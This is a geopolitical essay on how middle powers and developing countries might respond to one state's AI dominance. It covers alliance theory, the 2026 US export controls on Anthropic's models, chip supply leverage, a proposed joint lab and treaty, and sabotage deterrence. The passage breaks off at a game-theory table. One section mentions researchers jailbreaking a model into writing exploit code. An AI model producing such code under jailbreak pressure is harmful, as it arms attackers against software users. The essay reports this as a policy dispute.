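# How middle powers and the Global South would respond to one state's AI dominance

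## What one state's AI dominance would mean, and who would have to respond

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American companies own most of the specialised chips that such systems run on. AI dominance is a lead large enough that one state can decide who else gets the best AI systems and on what terms. On present evidence the United States is the most likely state to reach that position, and every other government would then have to decide how to respond. Four broad responses are familiar from earlier cases of lopsided power. A country can align with the leader, join others in checking it, keep its options open by building some capability of its own, or accept a share of the benefits in return for restraint. Analysts disagree about which of these most countries would choose. Their choices would also affect the United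 States, because American AI depends on machines and components from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

### Three degrees of dominance

The response depends a good deal on how large the lead is. The smallest lead is commercial: American firms sell the best models to anyone who can pay, much as with airliners or search engines. A third country (any state other than the leader and its main rival) then worries about prices, lost industries and where its citizens' data goes. It can respond with ordinary measures such as regulation, subsidy and faster adoption. It has little reason to balance against the leader, and no reason to accept the political disadvantages of alignment when it can buy access.

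AI dominance begins when the leading state can refuse to sell other countries access to its AI. Access then depends on the leader's goodwill as well as money, and AI becomes a matter for foreign ministries. At this degree of dominance, it makes sense for a third country to court the leader, bargain with it, look for another supplier or build a fallback. There is some evidence from 2026 about this degree of dominance.

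A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no other state or coalition could resist the leader. Once a state has it, balancing comes too late, and states that align with the leader get only what it chooses to give. The prospect of such a lead would therefore affect other governments mostly before any state achieves it. A government that expects another state to get there has equally good reasons to resist early, while it still has something to withhold, and to align early, while the leader still needs partners. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how a lead might grow towards that size: if advanced models can do AI research, they may improve their successors so quickly that the countries behind never catch up. Segal does not treat this as a given, and a finance minister deciding whether to fund a data centre cannot do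 so either.

Governments may not know what degree of dominance they face, because a model sold as an ordinary commercial product one week can be placed under export controls the next.

### Where the money, chips and models are

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The index's figure for China is $12.4 billion, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that this excludes much state-directed funding. By comparison, US public contracts and grants for AI totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, and European public contracts totaled about $3.7 billion.

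The largest companies spend far more than all of this on infrastructure. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 total for five technology companies at up to $828 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a total of more than $720 billion for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta alone, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Much of this spending, though not all, goes to AI. The European Commission hopes to raise about €30 billion in public and private money for up to seven AI "gigafactories".

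Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI, is concentrated where the investment is. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. Ownership is more lopsided than location because American companies also run data centres abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to a separate Epoch AI estimate that excludes smuggled chips. The true Chinese share is probably higher, because Epoch's median guess is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total.

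Counts of leading models show a smaller gap. South Korea's science ministry, using Epoch's list of notable models, counts 59 American models in 2025, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean. The Next Web (2026), reporting the Stanford index, gives 50 for the United States and 30 for China. By either count, China produced about three models for every five American ones, with a small fraction of the compute. The Next Web also reported that American models led Chinese ones by less than three percentage points on the index's measure of performance. That figure dates from the spring, before the strongest American models of 2026 came out, so it should not carry much weight now. Still, the American lead in inputs is far larger than any lead that public tests have shown in results, and Washington would need a lead in results to ration anything of value.

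### The access episode of April to July 2026

Washington briefly rationed access in the summer of 2026, but a company had restricted access first. On 7 April Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access.

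Foreign institutions began asking for the model almost at once. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) described banks around the world scrambling to test the model, which large US banks already had. In May, Semafor reported that Anthropic had denied European Union regulators access to it. Three Japanese banks had reportedly obtained it after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. On 2 June, Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, following weeks of work with its partners and the US government (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

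A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for all users, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export-control powers against a particular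 frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached).

The government cited national security, saying hostile actors might "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them past their safeguards, but the directive gave no specifics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On the day of the order, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's later tests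 supported the technical part of its reply, as every model it tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit.

Washington's order cutting off foreign access named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. On that account, the foreign partners admitted to Mythos Preview on 2 June kept that model but lost the newer ones. Some commentary confuses the two Mythos models. Winter-Levy (2026), for example, writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that Washington cut off foreign access to "Mythos" less than two weeks after Anthropic extended it to fifteen partner countries.

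Access returned in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, over 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On the same day OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, launched its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers needed government clearance. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and "global partners", among others. Washington later dropped that restriction as well.

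The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, with conditions, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments on security, reporting and cooperation over future models, and reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

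The direct harm over the eighteen days was limited. Older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese alternatives stayed available, and the order hurt American customers as much as foreign ones. Foreign customers may lose the protection of equal treatment next time, because a company that verifies nationality could comply by cutting off only foreigners.

The motive also remains in dispute. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as a continuation of the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme hawkishness, and was astonished that it covered Britain. Either motive would worry allies, because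 a security concern would return with each more capable model, and a domestic feud would make their access depend on quarrels in which they have no say.

### The countries that would have to respond

Middle powers are states with real economic, military or supply-chain weight but no frontier AI developer to match those of the United States or China. The British institute Chatham House adds that they aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle AI powers.

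Their bargaining assets vary. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), optics, wafers, chemicals and high-bandwidth memory, all of which the American chip industry needs. The Gulf states have capital, energy and land for data centres, and India has a very large market and many engineers. Winter-Levy distinguishes middle powers embedded in the AI supply chain from those merely exposed to its effects. Even the embedded ones would find their leverage awkward to use. US rules already reach some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology, and Brookings advises against using these supply positions to apply pressure at all, because it fears a confrontation would follow.

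The Global South comprises the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Two of them, India and Brazil, are also middle powers. Most of the others have little compute and no leading models. They can offer minerals, future users and sites for data centres, and together they hold a majority of votes in the UN General Assembly. Few of these assets are scarce enough for one country to gain much by threatening to withhold them. Segal wonders whether even middle powers can realistically control their own AI, let alone developing economies.

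### Four possible responses

A country can align with the leader, which international relations scholars call bandwagoning. It buys the leader's chips and models, matches its export controls and joins its initiatives, such as the US-led supply-chain group Pax Silica. In return it expects early and dependable access, and perhaps protection.

Balancing means building up arms or alliances to check a stronger state. Soft balancing uses diplomacy and economic measures for the same purpose. In AI, it might mean a laboratory funded by several governments, purchasing rules that favour non-American suppliers, or limits on exporting chipmaking equipment to the leader.

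A hedging country keeps ties with more than one side and some capability of its own, so that no single outcome is ruinous. Much of what governments call sovereign AI, the ability to develop, run or control AI in their own interests, is a form of hedging. A country might use American models day to day but keep domestic data centres and an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) in case the American service stops.

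Benefit-sharing is a bargain in which the leader provides AI access, compute, money or technology, often in return for restraint, such as a promise not to build certain systems or help the leader's rival. The usual model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons.

Governments mix these responses. Japan has signed up to Pax Silica and is also backing Noetra, a domestic effort to build models for robots and industry. Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. The four predictions are about which response would dominate once the leader became powerful enough to force a choice.

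### What divides the four predictions

Alignment and benefit-sharing both depend on the leader continuing to give its partners access after it has stopped needing them. If the leader would do so, spending billions on a second-rate national model is mostly waste. The interruption of access in June 2026 is evidence that it would not, though the quick restoration is some evidence that it would.

It also matters whether followers can keep up. Winter-Levy sorts possible futures by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", the practical advantage of the best systems over open or cheaper ones. When the premium is small, exclusion from the best systems does little harm and hedging is easy. If it were large and growing, a hedging country's fallback systems would no longer meet its needs, and countries would be pushed towards either the leader or a coalition against it.

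A second supplier would strengthen other countries' bargaining position even if its models were somewhat worse. Chinese developers already give away capable open-weight models, and a country that can use them has less to fear from an American refusal to supply it. China's ability to supply enough chips and data centres as well is much less certain.

A third country's bargaining power also depends on what it can offer the leader. A state whose factories the leader cannot replace may get firm terms. One that can offer only goodwill or a market for the leader's products has to accept the leader's terms, and might reasonably prefer a modest guaranteed share to a negotiation it would lose.

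Finally, balancing and any collective bargain over benefits both depend on whether many countries could act together. Each coalition member would be tempted to make a separate deal with the leader, and the leader would have strong reasons to offer one.

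## The case that most countries would align with the leader

If every member of a coalition against the leader would have reason to make a separate deal with it, most countries might make such deals without ever joining a coalition. Scholars of alliances have debated for decades how often states behave this way. The traditional view is that they seldom do, so anyone who argues for alignment has to explain why AI dominance would be different.

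### What alliance theory predicts

In *The Origins of Alliances*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (1987) argues that states respond to threats more than to power alone. A state is threatening if it is strong, close by, well armed for attack and apparently aggressive, and other states usually balance against it. Walt expects states to bandwagon, which he defines as aligning with the source of the danger, mainly when they are much weaker than the state threatening them, have no allies to turn to, or face a war already in progress.

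AI dominance would put many countries in something like that position. Kenya or Chile cannot change the size of an American lead. China would be the only alternative partner with comparable AI developers, and Japan, India and Taiwan have separate reasons to fear it. If the lead grew quickly, governments might also conclude that the contest was effectively decided. But the United States is an ocean away from most of these countries, which makes it less threatening by Walt's measure, so fear may explain only part of their behaviour.

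Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argues that states balance to keep what they have but usually bandwagon to get something they want, which they can do without facing any threat. He objects that Walt studied only states under serious external threat and so could not have found alliances made for gain. Italy declared war on France in 1940, and the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in 1945, largely for a share of the spoils. With AI, the spoils would be investment, data centres and early access to models.

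Schweller's argument fits some countries better than others. It mostly concerns states that wanted to overturn the existing order, whereas Germany, Canada and Japan today mainly want to keep their place in it. The Gulf states and India, which want to rise, are closer to the states he describes. Walt's study of superpower aid to the Middle East during the Cold War offers some contrary evidence. As Schweller reports, Walt found that economic and military aid by itself had little effect on which side states chose. Access to AI might not win allegiance either, although a dominant leader would face less competition as a donor than the superpowers did.

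William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American power after the Cold War was too great for other states to balance. Any challenger would have needed a large coalition, and its likely members were neighbours who would have feared each other's arms first. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes a continuing dispute between "primacists", who consider such dominance stable, and "restrainers", who think pursuing it overextends the leader and provokes resistance. Wohlforth's argument applies to AI only if other governments can see that the lead is large and expect it to last, because a government that thinks it is two years behind has less reason to give up than one that thinks it can never catch up.

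### Why a technological leader may resemble a sea power

The best statistical support for alignment comes from Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), which examined great-power coalitions over five centuries and treated the European continent and the global maritime system separately. Great powers often formed coalitions against the leading state in Europe, but did so much less often in the maritime system. When maritime power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were rarer and smaller, and alliances with the leading sea power were more frequent and larger than alliances against it. Even in Europe, according to Levy and Thompson's *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), great powers balanced systematically against land powers approaching hegemony, but not against weaker leading ones.

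Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers threaten other countries less than land powers do, because large armies can cross borders, seize territory and depose governments, while navies mostly cannot. The Dutch, British and American sea powers wanted markets more than they wanted other great powers' land. Other countries might resent the terms of trade, but Levy and Thompson think this resentment matters much less than the fear of invasion. A great power could also benefit from the leading sea power, for example by getting help against a dangerous neighbour or a place in its trading system. They extend the argument to air power, space power and economic dominance.

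Other countries would probably first experience an American lead in AI through products and terms of service. A government in Lisbon or Jakarta may dislike depending on American models without fearing for its territory. If so, the leader could become very strong without provoking a coalition against it.

The analogy has limits. The sea powers usually wanted open markets, whereas a leader that rations AI restricts access to one. Advanced AI may also let the leader disable other states' power grids, banks and ministries through cyberattacks, without sending an army, and a decisive strategic advantage would be the kind of threat that provoked coalitions against land powers. The study also covers great powers, which had more freedom to choose than most third countries do. It is better evidence about a commercial lead, or about AI dominance that the leader uses with restraint, than about a greater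 degree of dominance.

### Western Europe and Japan after 1945

The United States came out of the Second World War much richer than any other country and, for four years, the only one with nuclear weapons. Western European governments sided with it rather than combining against it. They took American aid under the Marshall Plan and pressed for a military commitment, which they got with the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. Japan had less choice about its first security treaty, signed in 1951 while American forces still occupied the country, but it renewed the alliance in 1960 despite enormous protests and has kept it since. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* describes the Cold War alliances as an uneven exchange in which the superpower kept its freedom of action and the smaller partners gained security.

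These countries bandwagoned in the sense that they joined the stronger side, but Walt would say they were balancing against the Soviet Union, which was nearer and looked more dangerous. So the precedent best fits countries that fear China or Russia today. NATO did outlive the Soviet Union and has since grown from 16 members to 32, though many of the new members joined because they feared Russia.

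Aligning with the United States gave West Germany and Japan access to the American market, which helped them rebuild their industries and eventually compete with American firms. The United States also used its position against its allies. In 1956 it applied financial pressure to make Britain abandon its invasion of Suez, and in 1986 it pressed Japan into an agreement to open its market to foreign chips. Neither country left its alliance with the United States. However, the United States needed bases and partners in Europe and East Asia throughout the Cold War, and a state with AI dominance might need much less from its allies.

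### Importing frontier AI and using it well

The AI version of the argument comes largely from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Ball, a former Trump adviser, argue that middle powers cannot win the race to build frontier AI but can compete, and even lead, in adapting it to their governments and economies. They leave open which contracts and institutions could guarantee long-term access to frontier AI, which is the weakest point of the strategy.

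Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country should want the best models even when adequate ones are cheaper, because in some activities the result depends on the gap between competitors' systems. A bank attacked by hackers with near-frontier tools, for example, needs a defence of similar quality. Government agencies with weak tools could also be overwhelmed by AI-written filings and legal challenges. In his view, middle powers cannot build such models themselves because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and their most ambitious projects aim at the capacity America had a year earlier. He thinks a second-rate national champion can do harm because it fails slowly. Ministers who have paid for it keep waiting for results, and may force public bodies and firms to use it in the meantime.

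Leicht accepts that importers run risks, and proposes a remedy for each. If suppliers raise prices or degrade the product, he says, customers need contracts and software that let them switch. Suppliers might also throttle access when computing power is short, so importers need several sources, because AI capability can't be stockpiled. He suggests preparing for a complete cut-off with secure domestic data centres for national-security work and a shared fallback developer, such as France's Mistral for European countries. He regards a cut-off as a last resort that would wreck the exporter's credibility. The June order suggests that Washington is more willing to cut off access than he assumes, although it reversed course within three weeks.

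In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht expects that a country that chooses self-sufficiency would protect its own AI companies, leaving its other firms with worse tools. Those firms would lose ground to foreign competitors and need protection too. Each extension of protection would make reopening more painful, because the outside economy would keep accelerating. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later re-entered world markets, but they were growing faster than the outside world, which today's ageing middle powers are not. Living standards could still rise, but the country would have a shrinking share of the world's wealth and little that the leader wanted. Leicht acknowledges that avoiding this would involve high payments, deep technological dependence and "geopolitical submission".

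The argument holds only if the frontier premium is large and lasting. It is also advice, which Leicht gives partly because he sees governments in Europe and East Asia doing the opposite, with procurement rules that favour domestic models. These policies are evidence against the prediction that middle powers would align voluntarily, at least while the lead is small enough to ignore.

### Davidson's bargain, and who would keep the gains

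Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought wants middle powers to demand more in return for their support. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and thinks the United States could eventually produce about 99% of world output. But it is not certain to beat China, so it needs help. In the first stage of his plan, middle powers provide that help and insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American firms, with comparable access for their armed forces. They would host data centres, adopt AI so widely that a cut-off would hurt the sellers, buy stakes in AI companies and back American foreign policy. If Washington refused their terms, they would be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Their alignment would therefore be conditional, and the threat could undermine some of the trust they are trying to earn.

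Davidson also explains why access might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI creates value in combination with complementary assets such as factories, physical labour, expert know-how, supplier relationships and trusted brands. His argument depends on AI companies capturing only a minority of the surplus and on most of the complementary assets being outside the United States. If American AI companies keep a share *c* of the surplus, and a fraction *f* of the complementary assets is abroad, other countries get (1 − *c*) × *f*. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so *f* might be 0.75. In that case, other countries would get 60% of the surplus if the companies keep 20%, but less than a quarter if the companies keep 70%.

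On the first premise, Forethought's post points out that producers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small fraction of the surplus, and that competition between AI companies may push prices down. This argument is reasonable while several firms sell freely. It is weaker if the US government controls exports, because it could restrict all the firms at once, or if scarce computing power keeps prices high. Better AI may also replace some of the complementary assets. Once a model can supply a German process engineer's knowledge, that knowledge is no longer scarce and earns much less.

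The second premise is true today, but "outside the United States" includes China, which has more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing. Countries with few factories and no famous brands would get little. The assets can also move. Reed (2026), summarising an interview with Leicht, notes that the United States would have an incentive to re-industrialise and cut its partners out, and AI that speeds up robotics and construction would make this easier. Both premises therefore become less plausible as the lead grows.

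### The Vassal's Wager

Critics call alignment with the expected winner the "Vassal's Wager". The bet succeeds only if the patron develops the decisive systems first, keeps control of them, and avoids a hugely destructive war with its rival. Even then, the winner could break its promises or violate the ally's sovereignty, and the ally could do nothing about it. Walt (1985) raised the same worry in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, writing that allying with the dominant power means trusting in its "continued benevolence", and that it is safer to join states that cannot easily dominate their allies. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that an early commitment by South Korea could be irreversible, while delay keeps the country valuable to both great powers.

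The lack of recourse is a stronger argument against alignment than the risk of a great-power war or an AI that nobody controls. Either of those would also harm neutral countries, so staying out offers little protection. They count against alignment mainly if allies' help speeds up the race, or if hosting American data centres makes allies targets.

Supporters can reply that a country outside the alliance would have no recourse either, and would probably be poorer. Leicht concedes that none of the economic positions he recommends is permanent, but says they give countries the resources to find the next one. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", meaning written terms on access and suspension, enough domestic expertise to judge foreign systems, and a way out. In the second stage of Davidson's plan, allies press the leader to build AI that would refuse to crush them.

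These safeguards are most useful while the leader still wants something from its allies, and Davidson warns that allies lose leverage the longer they wait. For a country with little to withhold, early alignment is probably the best choice. The Netherlands would give up much more by committing early, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. It therefore has more reason to consider what resistance could achieve.

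## The case that they would balance against it

The best-known theory of international politics predicts that other states would resist. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that no authority above states can make a strong one keep its promises, so the others, worried about what it might do later, arm themselves or join the weaker side. After the Cold War, he expected states to balance against the United States in this way, and thought Germany and Japan would become great powers again, perhaps with nuclear weapons. More than thirty years later, both are still American allies and neither has nuclear weapons. Waltz did say that his theory could not predict when a balance would return, which makes it a poor guide to AI, where a lead could become unbeatable before other states manage to counter it.

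Middle powers that wanted to balance against the dominant state would therefore have to start early, while it still protects many of them and they use its products every day. They would probably begin with measures milder than arms and alliances.

### Soft balancing or ordinary bargaining

In 2005 the political scientist Robert Pape used the term "soft balancing" for attempts to delay and frustrate the United States without confronting its military. States could refuse it the use of their territory, tie it up in diplomatic procedure, build economic blocs that excluded it, and signal that they might do more later. Pape's main example was the Iraq war of 2003. Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops invade from its soil, and France, Germany and Russia opposed a United Nations (UN) resolution authorising the war.

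Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied the same year that ordinary motives explained these episodes better. Germany's chancellor had just won an election in which the war was unpopular. Russia sold arms to China because its factories needed customers. Many governments thought invading Iraq was a mistake. If every quarrel with Washington is called balancing, no evidence could count against the theory. Brooks and Wohlforth would ask whether a government would have behaved differently if the United States had been less powerful.

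This is a useful test for AI policy, and much of what commentators call resistance fails it. A European subsidy for a chip factory, for example, creates jobs no matter who leads in AI. Stronger evidence of resistance would be a government making a real sacrifice to shrink the American lead or limit how the United States uses it. Five kinds of action would qualify.

### Withholding supplies

An American AI chip depends on several countries. TSMC in Taiwan uses ASML's lithography machines to manufacture the chips that Nvidia designs, and South Korean firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. Japanese firms make many of the wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals called photoresists.

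| Input | Who controls it | Time the United States would probably need to replace it | What the supplier would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), with German optics and lasers | Ten years or more | American-made light sources; US support for European defence |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), with the American firm Micron third | Three to five years | Tariffs; US protection against North Korea |
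| Advanced chip making | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung and the American firm Intel well behind | Five years or more at full volume | US arms and support against China |
| Photoresists and wafers | Mainly Japanese firms | One to three years for most products | Tariffs on cars; US protection against China |

ASML spent about two decades bringing its most advanced machines into mass production, and TSMC took more than four years to get from announcing its first Arizona plant to volume production there. These times are only a rough guide to how long replacing such suppliers would take, because a government might move faster in an emergency or if it had much better AI than anyone else. The suppliers' leverage is therefore probably greatest now.

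An embargo would also be hard to target at the United States. ASML sends most of its advanced machines to Taiwan and South Korea, so to slow American AI, the Dutch government would have to cut off two likely members of its own coalition. Machines already in factories would keep running as long as ASML serviced them. Refusing to service them would do damage sooner, but it would hurt the same customers.

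Japan tried something similar in 2019, when it tightened exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime labour. South Korean manufacturers kept their factories running and found other suppliers, and some Japanese firms lost business. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, points out that ASML's monopoly gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure, because Washington could retaliate through defence, finance and trade. He nevertheless thinks middle powers should bargain together for access to frontier models, combining ASML with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. Those other assets are easier to replace than ASML's machines, so the coalition's leverage would still depend on a few chip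 suppliers.

Withholding supplies looks most plausible as a threat to support a small demand. Washington might well guarantee equal access to commercial models to avoid a year of disruption, but it would be far less likely to give up a lead it considered vital to national security.

### A joint frontier model

*Import Imperatives*, Leicht's case for buying American models, assumes that Washington will keep selling them. In *The Moonshot*, an essay written during the June shutdown, Leicht (2026) works out what middle powers would need if those sales stopped. His answer is a single laboratory, owned by several governments and run like a private company, costing roughly $500 billion over four years.

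More than half of the money, $275–300 billion, would buy about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to house them. Staff would cost about $65 billion, because the project would have to hire researchers away from American companies without offering shares likely to rise sharply in value. Leicht allows $25 billion to buy existing firms such as Mistral, another $25 billion to rent computing power while the data centres are built, and about $16 billion for energy, grid improvements and American coding agents. He calls the remaining $80 billion "a package of bribes": electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters' support. He says his figures could be well off, but expects them to be of the right order of magnitude.

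Rich countries could afford this. Germany alone approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argued that mid-sized economies could not overcome the American and Chinese advantages on their own and proposed a frontier AI partnership among them.

Membership is a harder problem. Leicht thinks the European Union (EU), Canada and Australia could form the core, with Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand cooperating. He would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts they would join, because they value their security ties with Washington and could probably get better terms on their own. Without Japan and South Korea, the project would lose much of its hold over the chip supply chain.

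The project would need that hold because it would run on American chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales, members would withhold lithography machines and materials, and Nvidia, fearing for its own supplies, would lobby to restore the sales. He also hopes American officials would expect the project to fail and so not bother to stop it. That might work at first, but this protection would end if the project began to succeed.

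In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said he expects none of this to happen. No treasury would readily pay its share of a speculative project with no clear customers, and the United States could retaliate in unrelated areas such as tariffs or intelligence for Ukraine. Delay also raises the price as chips become scarcer and American laboratories pull further ahead. He estimates that the first six months of delay would add at least $100 billion, so governments might not become frightened enough to pay until they can no longer afford it.

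### A treaty against superintelligence

Another proposal is a treaty under which middle powers would try to stop everyone, including themselves, from building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task). It would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of world economic output and 20% of world population, so no member would have to provoke a superpower on behalf of a coalition too small to matter.

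The population threshold is the hard one to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce close to 30% of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. The EU and India together would pass both thresholds. Without India, the rich countries would need Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and several others to join them.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. They would agree in advance which kinds of research crossed a red line and how to penalize them. Penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation among the members. As membership grew, so would the disadvantages of staying out, and eventually even a superpower might prefer joining to isolation.

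The treaty's early members would lose the most, because they would give up American AI services while their competitors kept them. That might be tolerable if frontier AI offered only a small advantage over the alternatives. If the advantage was large, governments that joined would have to accept slower growth and weaker cyber defences in the hope that others would follow. The treaty's advocates concede that economic pressure may fail once a superpower believes total victory is close.

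For that case, the proposed treaty includes a self-defence clause, which would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right to use force. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a treaty cannot change the rights of states that never signed it. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, and Iraq then expanded its weapons programme in secret. A data centre would be a more ambiguous target than a reactor, because outsiders can't easily tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. The likely targets also belong to nuclear-armed states. The clause could start the war that the treaty was meant to prevent, and it would probably deter cautious governments from signing.

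### Turning to the rival

Middle powers could also help China catch up, which is closer to balancing as Waltz described it. Leicht mentions a threat to send chipmaking equipment to China as the coalition's last resort, and Davidson's plan for conditional alignment includes a similar threat. Washington would take it seriously because China has no domestic equal to the best machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Refusing to sell to American companies would only slow them, while selling to China would strengthen the competitor that Washington fears most.

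Among the countries with the most to sell, Taiwan and Japan could not convincingly threaten to defect to China, because a stronger China would endanger Taiwan directly and worry Japan. The Netherlands and Germany are farther away, but they would risk losing American protection against Russia. China would also have to offer enough help in return, and a country that sold it advanced chips could not take back the advantage if Beijing then ignored it. Most middle powers would probably gain more by keeping Washington worried that they might defect than by doing so.

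### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would try to stop any one state from achieving AI dominance. If that state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project by covertly degrading training runs, launching cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would openly try to gain dominance. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

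Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear escalation ladders, data centres away from cities and more transparency about what happens inside them, because a rival might mistake an ordinary project for a threat and attack it. Even with these measures, AI development has no event as visible as a missile launch. Progress comes in many small steps, and a government might not recognise the decisive one until afterwards.

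A middle power practising this kind of deterrence would have to find the project, damage it badly enough to matter, and survive the response. Russia, which has no frontier AI developer, is the clearest candidate because it has experienced hackers and a nuclear arsenal. France has its own nuclear weapons and capable intelligence services, but an attack on American data centres would end the alliance that much of its security depends on. Britain's nuclear missiles come from a pool it shares with the United States. Israel reportedly helped to damage Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, but it had American help, the target was a much weaker country, and Iran's programme recovered.

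Countries that host American data centres have the simpler option of cutting off the power. That would hurt customers and perhaps some research, though the leader could keep its most important training at home. For nearly all middle powers, then, sabotage is something China or Russia might do. Such sabotage could help middle powers by slowing the leader, or harm them by starting a conflict between nuclear powers.

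### Why five suppliers might not hold together

Withholding supplies, building a joint model and enforcing a treaty all require countries to refuse separate deals. Suppose five suppliers threaten an embargo unless the United States guarantees all of them access to its models. The guarantee is worth 10 to each supplier, and holding out costs each of them 2 in lost sales and tariffs. The embargo succeeds if at least four hold out. The United States privately offers each supplier a deal worth 3 if it keeps selling.

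| How many of the other four hold out | Payoff from holding out | Payoff from taking the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 8 | 13 |
| Three | 8 | 3 |
| Two or fewer | −2 | 3 |

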